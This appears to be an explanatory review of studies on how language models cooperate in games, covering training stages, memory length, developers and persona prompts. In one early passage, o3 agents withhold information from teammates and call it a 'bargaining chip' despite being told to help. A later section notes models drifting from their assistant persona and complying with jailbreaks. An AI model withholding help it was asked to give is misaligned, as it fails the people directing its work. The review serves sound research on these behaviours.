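A low score could mean that the agents wouldn't share or that they couldn't organise their own work. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software sends every request an agent ought to make, and the agents decide whether to answer, so a group that still does badly must be failing to share. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. Unwillingness to share can't lower the score here, so a low score indicates inability.

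| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Replies automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do poorly in normal play, for opposite reasons. Flash shares readily but can't manage the work. o3 can do almost all of the work when others' help is guaranteed, but it withholds its own help. Its private notes support this reading, since 39% of them explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment has no market. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as completing a task, nearly tripled the number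 of tasks that the o3 agents completed.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of the requests it received in normal play, which suggests it wasn't hoarding information. Yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over sending requests, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 39% to 19%. Automating the requests shouldn't make an agent do worse, even if it is unwilling to share. The software asks every agent that holds a missing piece for that piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages. If so, the condition doesn't test willingness alone.

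Yadav and colleagues also compared the eight models' scores in normal play with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.16, and they conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The o3 result is more informative, because one clear case is enough to show that a very capable model can fail to help when told to.

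Models can also show the opposite combination, contributing when they have no reason to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models in a game loosely based on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches its target of 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses everything with probability *p*.

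A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives up 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Contributing therefore benefits the group only when 20 > 40(1 − *p*), which requires a risk *p* above one half. At a risk of 10%, each player expects 36 units if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone contributes an equal share to meet the target.

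Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because several models correctly identified which strategy earned more when asked separately. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did.

The prompt partly explains this behaviour. It stated that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Replacing the moral language with neutral wording made no difference, but telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the pointless contributions. Even then, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted sensibly to the risk, contributing little when it was low and an equal share when it was high.

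At low risk, these models' cooperation makes every member of the group worse off, including themselves, yet a cooperation rate would still rank them highly. Huynh and colleagues found that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it when it plays. They tested only one model from each developer, so their results can't show whether a larger version would do better.

### Developers and generations

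Affonso's models were much more alike in skill than in cooperation. In coordination games, where both players gain by matching their choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. On strategic depth, measured with games such as guessing a fraction of the average guess, they scored between 0.54 and 0.90. The standard deviation divided by the mean, a measure of relative spread, was 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation rates. So being good at games doesn't guarantee that a model will cooperate.

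Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. This conclusion rests on averages and ranges, without a formal test, because most developers contributed too few models. In a rough calculation from Affonso's published rates, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, but sorting them into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine frontier models from the other 16 accounts for 36%, compared with an expected 4% for a random division into two groups. The 36% is inflated because the frontier models met different partners, but it is still far from clear that developer matters more than tier.

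The developer effect is strongest among the frontier models, which all faced the same fixed strategies. The four from Anthropic cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, and the five from OpenAI and Google between 23% and 56%. The cheaper models do not follow this pattern. Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

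Cooperation also varies between generations of the same developer's models. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive generations. Cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o) to 39% (GPT-4.1) to 6% (GPT-5) in its Mini models, and from 15% to 1.5% in its Nano models. Over roughly the same period, cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 29% (2.5) to 57% (3). Neither trend holds for the companies' larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 36%, was well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. Even allowing for the imprecision of the frontier figures, a company's previous model is a poor predictor of how cooperative its next one will be.

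The same instability appears in open models of a fixed size. Bin Tareaf found that Alibaba's Qwen1.5 cooperated in 7% of rounds and Qwen2.5 in 100%. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so scale can't explain the difference.

Studies of newer models suggest that the gaps between developers depend on the game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) covers nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Tewolde and colleagues had found almost the same thing. In Affonso's data, where most of the games were repeated, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time and Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time. Their cooperation there must depend at least partly on playing the same partner again, or on how the researchers phrased the question.

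*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that frontier models from three developers behaved fairly similarly in a repeated game. Together, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with partners who played generously and 18% of the time with partners who played extortionately. With a gap that large, the partner's strategy can easily affect cooperation more than the model's developer does.

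These results count against the idea that capability itself makes models cooperative. In the one-shot game, the only model that cooperates is one of the least capable. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with reasoning training contributed less in public goods games and concludes that greater capability doesn't automatically bring cooperation. More capable models may be better at recognising when cooperation can benefit them. That would explain both their defection in one-shot games and their sensitivity to partners in repeated ones, but not o3's refusal to give free help.

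### Why comparing developers can't identify the cause

Even a large, stable gap in cooperation between different developers' models wouldn't show what caused it, and neither does a gap between models from the same company. GPT-5 Mini differs from GPT-4.1 Mini in its pretraining and post-training, and it reasons before it answers. Any of these differences could have lowered its cooperation. Companies keep most of the details secret, so outsiders can't adjust for them, and 25 models would be too few to separate so many influences even if the details were public.

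Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models resemble each other because of constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the results. This is plausible, and Anthropic's models do mention fairness more often than other models when they explain their moves. But they also share many other things, and Affonso accepts that observational data can't identify the mechanism. Anyone who credits constitutional AI would also have to explain why Anthropic's Haiku models cooperate so much less than the frontier models.

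The label "developer" covers many decisions, which each company revises with every release. Google made both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but their cooperation rates differ by 49 points. The difference could come from changes in the amount of computation, the mixture of training text, the people who rated the answers, or all of them.

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would need several models that differ only in size, each in a tuned and an untuned version. The GPT-3 comparison comes closest to that design, but its tuned models also differ in training. The effect of training is much easier to isolate because some open models have published intermediate versions.

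## How demonstration and preference training change cooperation

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues tested seven families of small open models and found that, on average, base models cooperated more in long games than the tuned models made from them. Most of the drop came with demonstration training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training a model as an assistant made it cooperative, but three base models that cooperate in almost every situation account for much of the result.

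### The experiment

Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds, a setup called self-play. In the prompt, they gave the chance of another round as 99%, told players to aim for points over the long run, and showed them either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. They used 84 sets of payoffs across seven games and ran each set five times.

The game closest to a standard prisoner's dilemma is a donation game for three. Each player starts with 2 points and can pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two. If c and b are both 0.6, everyone ends the round with 2.6 points when all three donate and 2 when nobody does. A player who donates nothing while the others donate ends with 3.2. In a single round, donating always leaves the donor c worse off. In the repeated game, the grim trigger threshold is

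δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = c / 2b.

The least generous payoffs have 2b equal to 1.1c, which puts the threshold at 91%. The prompt's 99% is above that, so players who cared only about their own points could sustain cooperation in every version.

In the common-pool game, players take a little or a lot from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost. In the assurance game, joining a project pays slightly more than a safe alternative, but only if enough players join.

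A high cooperation rate isn't equally good in all of these games. In the volunteer's dilemma, three volunteers achieve no more than one, so two of the contributions are wasted. In the assurance game, players benefit from joining if the others join, so the game tests coordination more than selflessness.

The table gives average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible. The final training stage was preference training in six families (DPO in four, RLHF in two) and reinforcement learning on maths problems in DeepSeekMath, a specialist maths model.

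| Game | Base | After demonstration training | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Tuned models also cooperated less on average in a trust game, in which an investor can give money to two trustees, who may return some of it. In the donation and public goods games, they earned fewer points because they cooperated less, since each contribution adds a fixed amount to the group's total.

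The seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, showed the opposite result. Two players each name a claim. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher one. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, although both do better if both claim a lot. Base models' claims averaged 40% of the way from the lowest permitted amount to the highest. The average rose to 67% after demonstration training and was 62% after the final stage. If high claims count as cooperation, tuning made models more cooperative in this game.

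### Are base models kinder?

Some of the base models' averages are close to 50%, which random choice would also produce, so they are weak evidence that base models are kinder and that training makes them selfish. In the donation game, the base average stays between 53% and 54% however much a donation benefits the others. A player who cared about the others would presumably donate more when it helped them more.

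But random choice can't explain the averages of 76% in the volunteer's dilemma and 87% in the assurance game. The pattern is clearer when the seven base models are separated, as in the table. Its figures average the rates that Liu and colleagues published for each payoff setting with 40 rounds visible. The last column shows the average claim as a percentage of the permitted range.

| Base model | Donation | Public goods | Common pool | Volunteer | Assurance | Traveler's claim |
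|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% | 99% | 91% | 97% | 99% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 98% | 84% | 98% | 99% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% | 63% | 51% | 73% | 32% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42% | 37% | 44% | 36% | 41% | 37% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2% | 10% | 48% | 57% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 16% | 26% | 91% | 100% | 58% |

No base model is typical of the group's 54% average cooperation rate in the donation game. InternLM2 is the most likely to be choosing almost at random, since it cooperates 36% to 44% of the time in all five games and hardly reacts to the payoffs. Mistral could be choosing almost at random in three of the games, but it cooperates noticeably more in the other two.

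SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 are clearly not choosing at random, but their behaviour doesn't look like kindness either. SmolLM2 cooperates in nearly every round of the first five games, yet makes almost the lowest possible claim in the traveler's dilemma. A habit of picking the first option would produce both results if the prompt listed the cooperative action first in the other games and the lowest claim first in this one. The action labels in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, fit this explanation. Contributing was action 0 in its public goods game, and the highest claim was action 3 in its traveler's dilemma.

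Self-play could then reinforce such a habit. After 40 recorded rounds of cooperation, the most natural continuation of the text is more cooperation.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3 behave more like players who understand the incentives. They almost never donate, but they almost always join the assurance project, where joining is the better choice if the others join. OLMo 3 also volunteers less as the cost rises, from 83% of the time when the cost is an eighth of the benefit to 30% when it is seven eighths. The two are the most recent of the seven base models, so their pretraining may well have included instruction data, as Qwen2's did. If so, comparing them with their tuned versions would understate the effect of instruction training.

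The three habitual cooperators account for about 90% of the fall in donations between the base models and demonstration training. Without them, the average donation rate would be 23% for base models, 16% after demonstration training and 13% after the final stage. In the public goods game, the trend would reverse, with contributions rising from 28% to 38% and then 47%. Excluding models after seeing the results isn't a proper test, but it shows how much the averages depend on these three.

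In four of the seven model families, the final version contributed more in the public goods game than the base model. The clearest case is Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face made from Mistral. Its contribution rate rose from 48% in the base model to 54% after demonstration training and 89% after DPO.

DeepSeekMath's cooperation rate fell from 99% to 36% and then 4% in the same game. Its later training concentrated on maths, so cooperation can evidently fall sharply without training on how to treat other people. The maths training may simply have disrupted the base model's habit. Base Llama-3-8B also leaned more strongly towards "Cooperate" than its tuned version, but these results don't show that pretraining produces a preference for helping others.

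All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the GPT-3 experiments, the tuned models became more cooperative with size while the base models didn't, so a comparison of much larger models could give different results.

### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

*COOPSHIFT* mainly examined how training changes the effect of memory. Averaged over six games (all except the traveler's dilemma), showing models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 points after demonstration training and 10.9 points after the final training stage. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies what they call the memory curse.

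Most of the additional decline, 6.9 points, is already present after demonstration training, and the final stage adds 2.8. These estimates are imprecise because there are only seven families. The 95% interval for the 6.9 points runs from about 0.2 to 13.7, and the interval for the 2.8 points includes zero. InternLM2 is an exception, since its base model fell 7.6 points with a longer record and its tuned versions fell less than 3.

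*The Memory Curse* tested seven larger or more widely used open models. Each model played four games of up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Liu and colleagues found that in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the model saw more past rounds. It stayed at 95% or more in the other 10.

The effect of a longer record depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw a record of 2 rounds and 21% when it saw 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in that game whenever it saw a record, but its contributions in the public goods game fell from 75% to 4%.

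Having no record of earlier rounds usually reduced cooperation too. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 3% of prisoner's dilemma rounds without a record and in every round when it could see even one earlier round. A player who can't see earlier rounds can't reciprocate, and knows that the partner can't either. Human experiments have also found that people cooperate most with records of intermediate length.

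One reason a long record might hurt is that a single defection stays visible for longer. Suppose three players each defect by accident 1% of the time. A record of 2 rounds contains 6 moves, and the chance that at least one is a defection is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

If each move has a 1% chance of being a defection, a record of 40 rounds, or 120 moves, has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of containing at least one. If players respond to any visible defection by defecting, the longer record makes retaliation likely, which then adds new defections to the record. A player who sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing the original defection, which has much the same effect as forgiving it.

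To test whether cooperation had fallen because of the prompt's length or its content, Liu and colleagues kept an 80-round record in the trust game but replaced 78 of the rounds with invented cooperative ones. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone can't be the cause. The experiment doesn't show that the models had regained trust, though, since they could have been imitating the cooperative record.

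Groups whose players see different amounts of history give some evidence about who causes cooperation to break down. When Meta's Llama 4 Scout played the trust game against a copy of itself, one player could see 80 past rounds and the other only 2. The player with the longer record cooperated 28 points less than the other. Both were in the same interaction, so the difference must come from how much of it each could see.

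Written reasoning often makes the decline worse. In the original experiment, each model had to explain its thinking before it moved. Without this requirement, Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose from 7% to 100% in one game. This is an extreme case, because the researchers highlighted the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter as well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on explanations based on long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate rather than to consider long-term consequences. The rise in the traveler's dilemma suggests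 that it learned more than the label of one action, because the cooperative action had a different label in that game.

This complicates the claim that tuning amplifies the memory curse. A base model that cooperates in 99% of rounds regardless of the record can't show much of a decline. With the longer record, SmolLM2's base model changed by 0.0 points, while its two tuned versions changed by 16 and 18. Tuning may have made the model less forgiving or made it respond to the record for the first time.

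Another test in *COOPSHIFT* separates the effect of seeing the record from the effect of playing with different partners. Liu and colleagues gave the tuned models saved records from earlier public goods games and asked for one decision, then asked again with the records hidden. When the prompt said the game would probably continue, showing the records lowered contributions from 58% to 42% in models tested after demonstration training, and from 63% to 41% in models tested after the final stage of training.

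Showing the records also lowered contributions, by 16 and 12 points, when the prompt said this was the last round. A self-interested player should contribute nothing in the last round, whatever happened before. So the tuned models' contributions seem to depend on how others behaved, and not only on future earnings. But the last-round effects vary a lot between families, and the shorter prompt could account for part of the difference.

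### Where later training raises cooperation

Preference or reward training doesn't always reduce cooperation. When Liu and colleagues presented a single decision with no history and no mention of later rounds, models from this final stage of training contributed 8.6 points more in the public goods game than models with demonstration training alone. They also cooperated about 3 points more in both the common-pool game and the volunteer's dilemma. With repeated play and 40 visible rounds, the public goods advantage disappeared, and the final-stage models cooperated about 7 points less in the other two games.

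The evidence is most consistent in the volunteer's dilemma, where all seven families moved in the same direction between one-shot and repeated play. In the other games, families differ by much more than the average effect. Still, an evaluation that uses only isolated questions could rank two versions of a model in the wrong order for longer interactions.

Training can also make models more sensitive to whether a game will continue. Another test changed only whether the prompt described the round as the last or as 99% likely to be followed by another. The prospect of more rounds raised restraint in the common-pool game by 6 points in base models, 14 after demonstration training and 25 after the final stage. This is what a player who understood the value of future cooperation would do. But in the public goods game, the prospect of more rounds made almost no difference. Averaged over all the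 stages, models contributed 74% of the time in a round described as the last and 73% when the game was likely to continue.

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade family starts from the Qwen3 8B base model. Nvidia released a version after each training stage, so cooperation can be compared from one stage to the next. The table gives average cooperation in the six games other than the traveler's dilemma. The last row shows the model after three further stages, which used maths, programming and software repair tasks.

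| Stage | One-shot | Repeated, 40 rounds visible | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58% | 54% | −6 points |
| Demonstration training | 39% | 46% | −11 points |
| RLHF | 51% | 39% | −20 points |
| Instruction-following training | 66% | 56% | −12 points |
| Final model | 60% | 54% | −10 points |

In long games, cooperation fell by 16 points over two stages of post-training and then rose by 17 in the next, so comparing only the base and final models would show almost no change. The stage that raised cooperation was reinforcement learning that rewards the model for meeting explicit requirements about its response. It isn't aimed at how the model treats others, so its effect on cooperation was presumably accidental.

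Instruction-following training did not clearly improve the model's judgement about when to cooperate. In five of the games, Liu and colleagues measured how much cooperation dropped as it became less worthwhile. The drop was 12.6 points after RLHF but only 0.8 points after instruction-following training. With instruction-following training, the model cooperated more often, but its rate of cooperation depended less on whether cooperating was worthwhile.

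Nemotron is a single family, and another developer's instruction-following stage might work differently. In the wider experiment, about 90% of the variation in how demonstration training changed public goods contributions was between families, and only about 10% was between payoff settings within a family. Training recipes and base models evidently vary too much for demonstration training to have one predictable effect.

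### Predicting people is different from playing

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, covering more families and larger models, up to about 72 billion parameters. Base models predicted people's choices better in multi-round games, while tuned models did better in one-shot games.

A similar reversal occurs within the multi-round games. In the first round of a bargaining game, tuned models predicted better than base models in 61 of 93 comparisons. From the second round onwards, base models predicted better in 82 of 86. Negotiation and persuasion games showed the same switch, though the tuned models' first-round lead was smaller. The rules are the same in every round, so the difference probably comes from the accumulated history.

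Predicting a choice is a different task from making one, so prediction results don't show that base models are more cooperative players. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so an ideal predictor that knows nothing else gives cooperation a probability of 0.37. As a player, this predictor would never cooperate if an experimenter always took its most probable action, and would cooperate 37% of the time if the experimenter sampled from its probabilities, but neither rate would measure its willingness to help.

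A player who always defects in the one-shot game earns as much as possible, but would predict people badly by assuming that they do the same. A generous player could predict very well when others will retaliate. Predictive accuracy is relevant to competence, because anticipating a partner's reaction helps a player sustain cooperation, but it doesn't measure how willing the player is to cooperate.

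Shapira and colleagues call tuned models' lean towards approved behaviour a normative bias. But it isn't obvious which norm applies in a social dilemma. The people who rate a model's answers probably approve of cooperation and fairness, whereas game theory prescribes defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The direct evidence comes from 2,416 one-shot games, in which tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with game theory's equilibrium choices, compared with 0.28 for base models. This fits *COOPSHIFT*'s finding that tuned models often cooperate less, and doesn't support the idea that tuning simply makes models nicer.

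To explain how preference training could have such effects, Shapira and colleagues point to a standard formula. Training that maximises a reward while staying close to the original model leads, in theory, to

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀(x) is the original probability of a response, r(x) is its reward and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose the original model is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If defecting earns a reward higher by β, the odds become e to 1, or about 73% for defection. If the difference is 2β, the figure is 88%. A modest preference among raters can therefore make uncommon behaviour, such as retaliation or bluffing, rarer still.

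The formula can't explain most of what happened in *COOPSHIFT*, because the largest changes came with demonstration training, which doesn't maximise a reward. The formula also doesn't predict which action will earn more reward. Few raters judge moves in a donation game, so any effect of preference training on those moves must carry over from other kinds of request.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, support the broader claim about prediction. They assembled records of 208,021 people making nearly 26 million choices in psychology and economics experiments, including public goods games and other repeated games. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted these choices better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison.

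The effect is consistent but small. Binz and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. It averaged 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Greater certainty alone doesn't explain the effect. If tuning had only made the models too confident, they would still have picked the most likely human choice as often as base models did, but they picked it less often.

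Binz and colleagues found that tuned models performed worse in every type of experiment, which seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that tuned models performed better in one-shot games. The two studies share some one-shot game data, but the prompts may explain the different results. Binz and colleagues included each participant's full session, so even in a series of unrelated one-shot games, the prompt contained that person's previous choices. Shapira and colleagues presented each one-shot game separately and predicted the average choice of many people.

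Earlier research reached the opposite conclusion. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF brings models closer to human behaviour, and *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen) reached a similar conclusion by comparing versions of GPT-3 on language tasks. The newer results suggest that the effect changed as post-training developed. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the average disadvantage from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Four of the seven families in *COOPSHIFT* start from base models released in 2024, so its averages may also not reflect how current post-training affects cooperation.

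## What changing the persona does

A base model and its tuned version are different networks, so they may differ in ability as well as in their tendency to cooperate. A simpler experiment uses one network and changes only the character it plays. The experimenter puts a line such as "You are selfish" before the rules of the game, then compares the model's choices with those it makes under a different line or none.

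Giving a model a persona through a prompt doesn't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so its capabilities stay the same. If it cooperates under one persona and defects under another, capability alone can't explain how it plays. If it plays the same way with no persona as with a kind one, but differently with a ruthless one, its default character is presumably closer to the kind one.

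### Early evidence for a cooperative default

Chan and colleagues tried four personas on the instruct versions of GPT-3. The "game theorist" follows game theory. The "altruistic" character does what is best for the collective, however much it harms them. The other two were a very wise character and a "tough but fair" one, who deals fairly but looks out for their own interest. In the largest model, the game theorist persona made cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and equal offers in the dictator game much less common. The other three personas made an insignificant difference compared with no persona, which the researchers suggest may be evidence of the model's "default" role.

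This also helps explain why the same models had ignored whether a game was one-shot or repeated. The largest model could give the self-interested answer with a suitable prompt, so its usual cooperation wasn't simply a failure to find the case for defecting. But "game theorist" may have worked as a cue, because so much writing about game theorists and the prisoner's dilemma ends in defection that a model could give the textbook answer without working through the incentives.

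The three personas that changed nothing are weaker evidence, because a model that is bad at playing roles would also seem to have a firm default. The effect of the game theorist persona grew with each new version of text-davinci, and Chan and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning was making the model better at playing roles. Many of their scenarios also weren't proper prisoner's dilemmas, which could have hidden a modest effect of the altruistic persona.

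Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, ran a larger test on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three prompts for each of four kinds of character. The selfish characters included a "cunning strategist" and a "calculating politician". For comparison, they used three neutral prompts: "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant", and an empty prompt. Each character played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, it played against simple programs that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with either cooperation or defection. The researchers randomised the labels and the order of the options.

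| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, players with neutral prompts cooperated nearly as much as those with cooperative prompts. They also reciprocated in a similar way, cooperating more with partners who cooperated. But in the dictator game, players with neutral prompts gave less than half as much as the cooperative characters, and at least half the time they gave nothing.

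A selfish player also had reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs were $7, $5, $3 and $0. Against a tit-for-tat partner who opens by cooperating, defecting in all six rounds earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22. Cooperating throughout earns 6 × 5 = $30, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns $32. Some of the neutral players' cooperation may therefore have been strategic. Wording may also explain part of the difference, since only the dictator prompt gave the object as earning money "for yourself".

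The averages also leave out games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer, about 15% of the neutral prisoner's dilemmas and 4% of the cooperative ones. They combine "You are a helpful assistant" with the other two neutral prompts, so they can't show whether that line has an effect of its own.

Phelps and Russell argue that a model has no intrinsic behaviour. In their view, a prompt selects one character from a large space of possible ones, and even the familiar helpful assistant typically depends on instructions that the user can't see. Their results show that the prompt matters a great deal, but the model matters too, because the same personas played differently in different versions of GPT-3.5. In the November 2023 version, the altruistic characters cooperated at least 75% of the time with every type of partner. In the two earlier versions, they cooperated much less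 with partners who defected. The prompts were identical, so OpenAI must have changed something in the model that affected how it played altruistic characters.

Chatbots from around the same time also played a trust game differently depending on their persona. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. A sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the receiver gets triple that amount, and the receiver then returns as much of their new total as they like. In a one-shot game, the receiver gets nothing for the points they return.

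With no persona, chatbots playing the receiver in the one-shot game returned between 23% and 32% of their total, more than the human average of 17%. With a selfish persona, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard returned 17%. With an unselfish persona, the chatbots returned more than they did by default, between 37% and 50%. Across all the games, changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the chatbot.

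Selfish senders still passed on between 20% and 49% of their points. That could be a sensible gamble, because a sender who passes on all 12 points profits if the receiver returns more than a quarter of the resulting 48. But each chatbot played both sides, and the selfish Claude was sending points to a receiver who returned none. It also played erratically, opening a six-round game by sending 66% but sending only 18% when each round had a one-in-six chance of ending the game early.

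These figures may not measure decisions in the usual sense. Ou and colleagues asked the chatbots for the one-shot games in batches of 30, so the chatbots were in effect filling in a table of plausible results for two players. The persona games also came after the default ones, which may have encouraged the chatbots to exaggerate the difference between the two.

### The default character inside the model

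If the default persona belongs to the model and not just to the prompt, it should be visible in the model's internal activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 240 questions as each character under each of five prompts. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector (a list of numbers) for each character. They also made a vector for the default assistant, from answers the model gave with a neutral system prompt or none.

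The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average character:

**axis = v(default) − average of v(character)**

The further a model's activations lie along the Assistant Axis, the more the model resembles its default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the characters differ most, and it was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Reviewers and consultants are near one end of this direction, and bards and ghosts are near the other. The default assistant is only 3% of the way in from the end of the characters' range.

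A trained model has a default character even when the prompt doesn't mention one, but Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it. When they pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end, models more readily took on another identity completely. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted from the assistant character without intervention, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

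The axis's link to cooperation is less clear. "Generous" is among the five traits closest to the default assistant in Qwen and Llama, which would fit a cooperative default. But Gemma's five include "calm" and "methodical" and no trait related to generosity, and Llama's also include "strategic". Lu and colleagues' steering tests on chat models measured how readily the models took on roles and how often they complied with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), not how they played games.

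A researcher could test the axis in a social dilemma by keeping the prompt fixed, pushing the activations towards or away from the assistant end, and measuring how often the model cooperated. This would be a broader intervention than steering a model towards a single trait such as agreeableness. The test would also need random directions for comparison, because one random direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried made Llama-3-8B lean towards "Cooperate".

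### When persona prompts misfire

Some models barely respond to a persona. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies in Portuguese and gave them to four small open models. One character is a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, and another is a student who refuses to take advantage of anyone. Each character played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no assigned personality. The players exchanged messages before each round, then chose "split" or "steal".

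Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral's Ministral 3 split in every round of most of their sessions, even though a quarter of the characters were designed to be self-interested. Google's two Gemma models varied more. Across all four models, self-interested and analytical characters stole from a cooperating partner more often than the others, though there were only two analytical characters.

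The experiment can't establish that a cooperative default overrode the selfish biographies. Leon and colleagues report 160 sessions, exactly enough to cover every combination of 20 personas, four models and two settings for how randomly the models chose their words. That leaves no sessions for a model without a persona. A selfish player would also have reason to keep splitting with a partner who did the same. And Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its message, which gave its partner advance notice.

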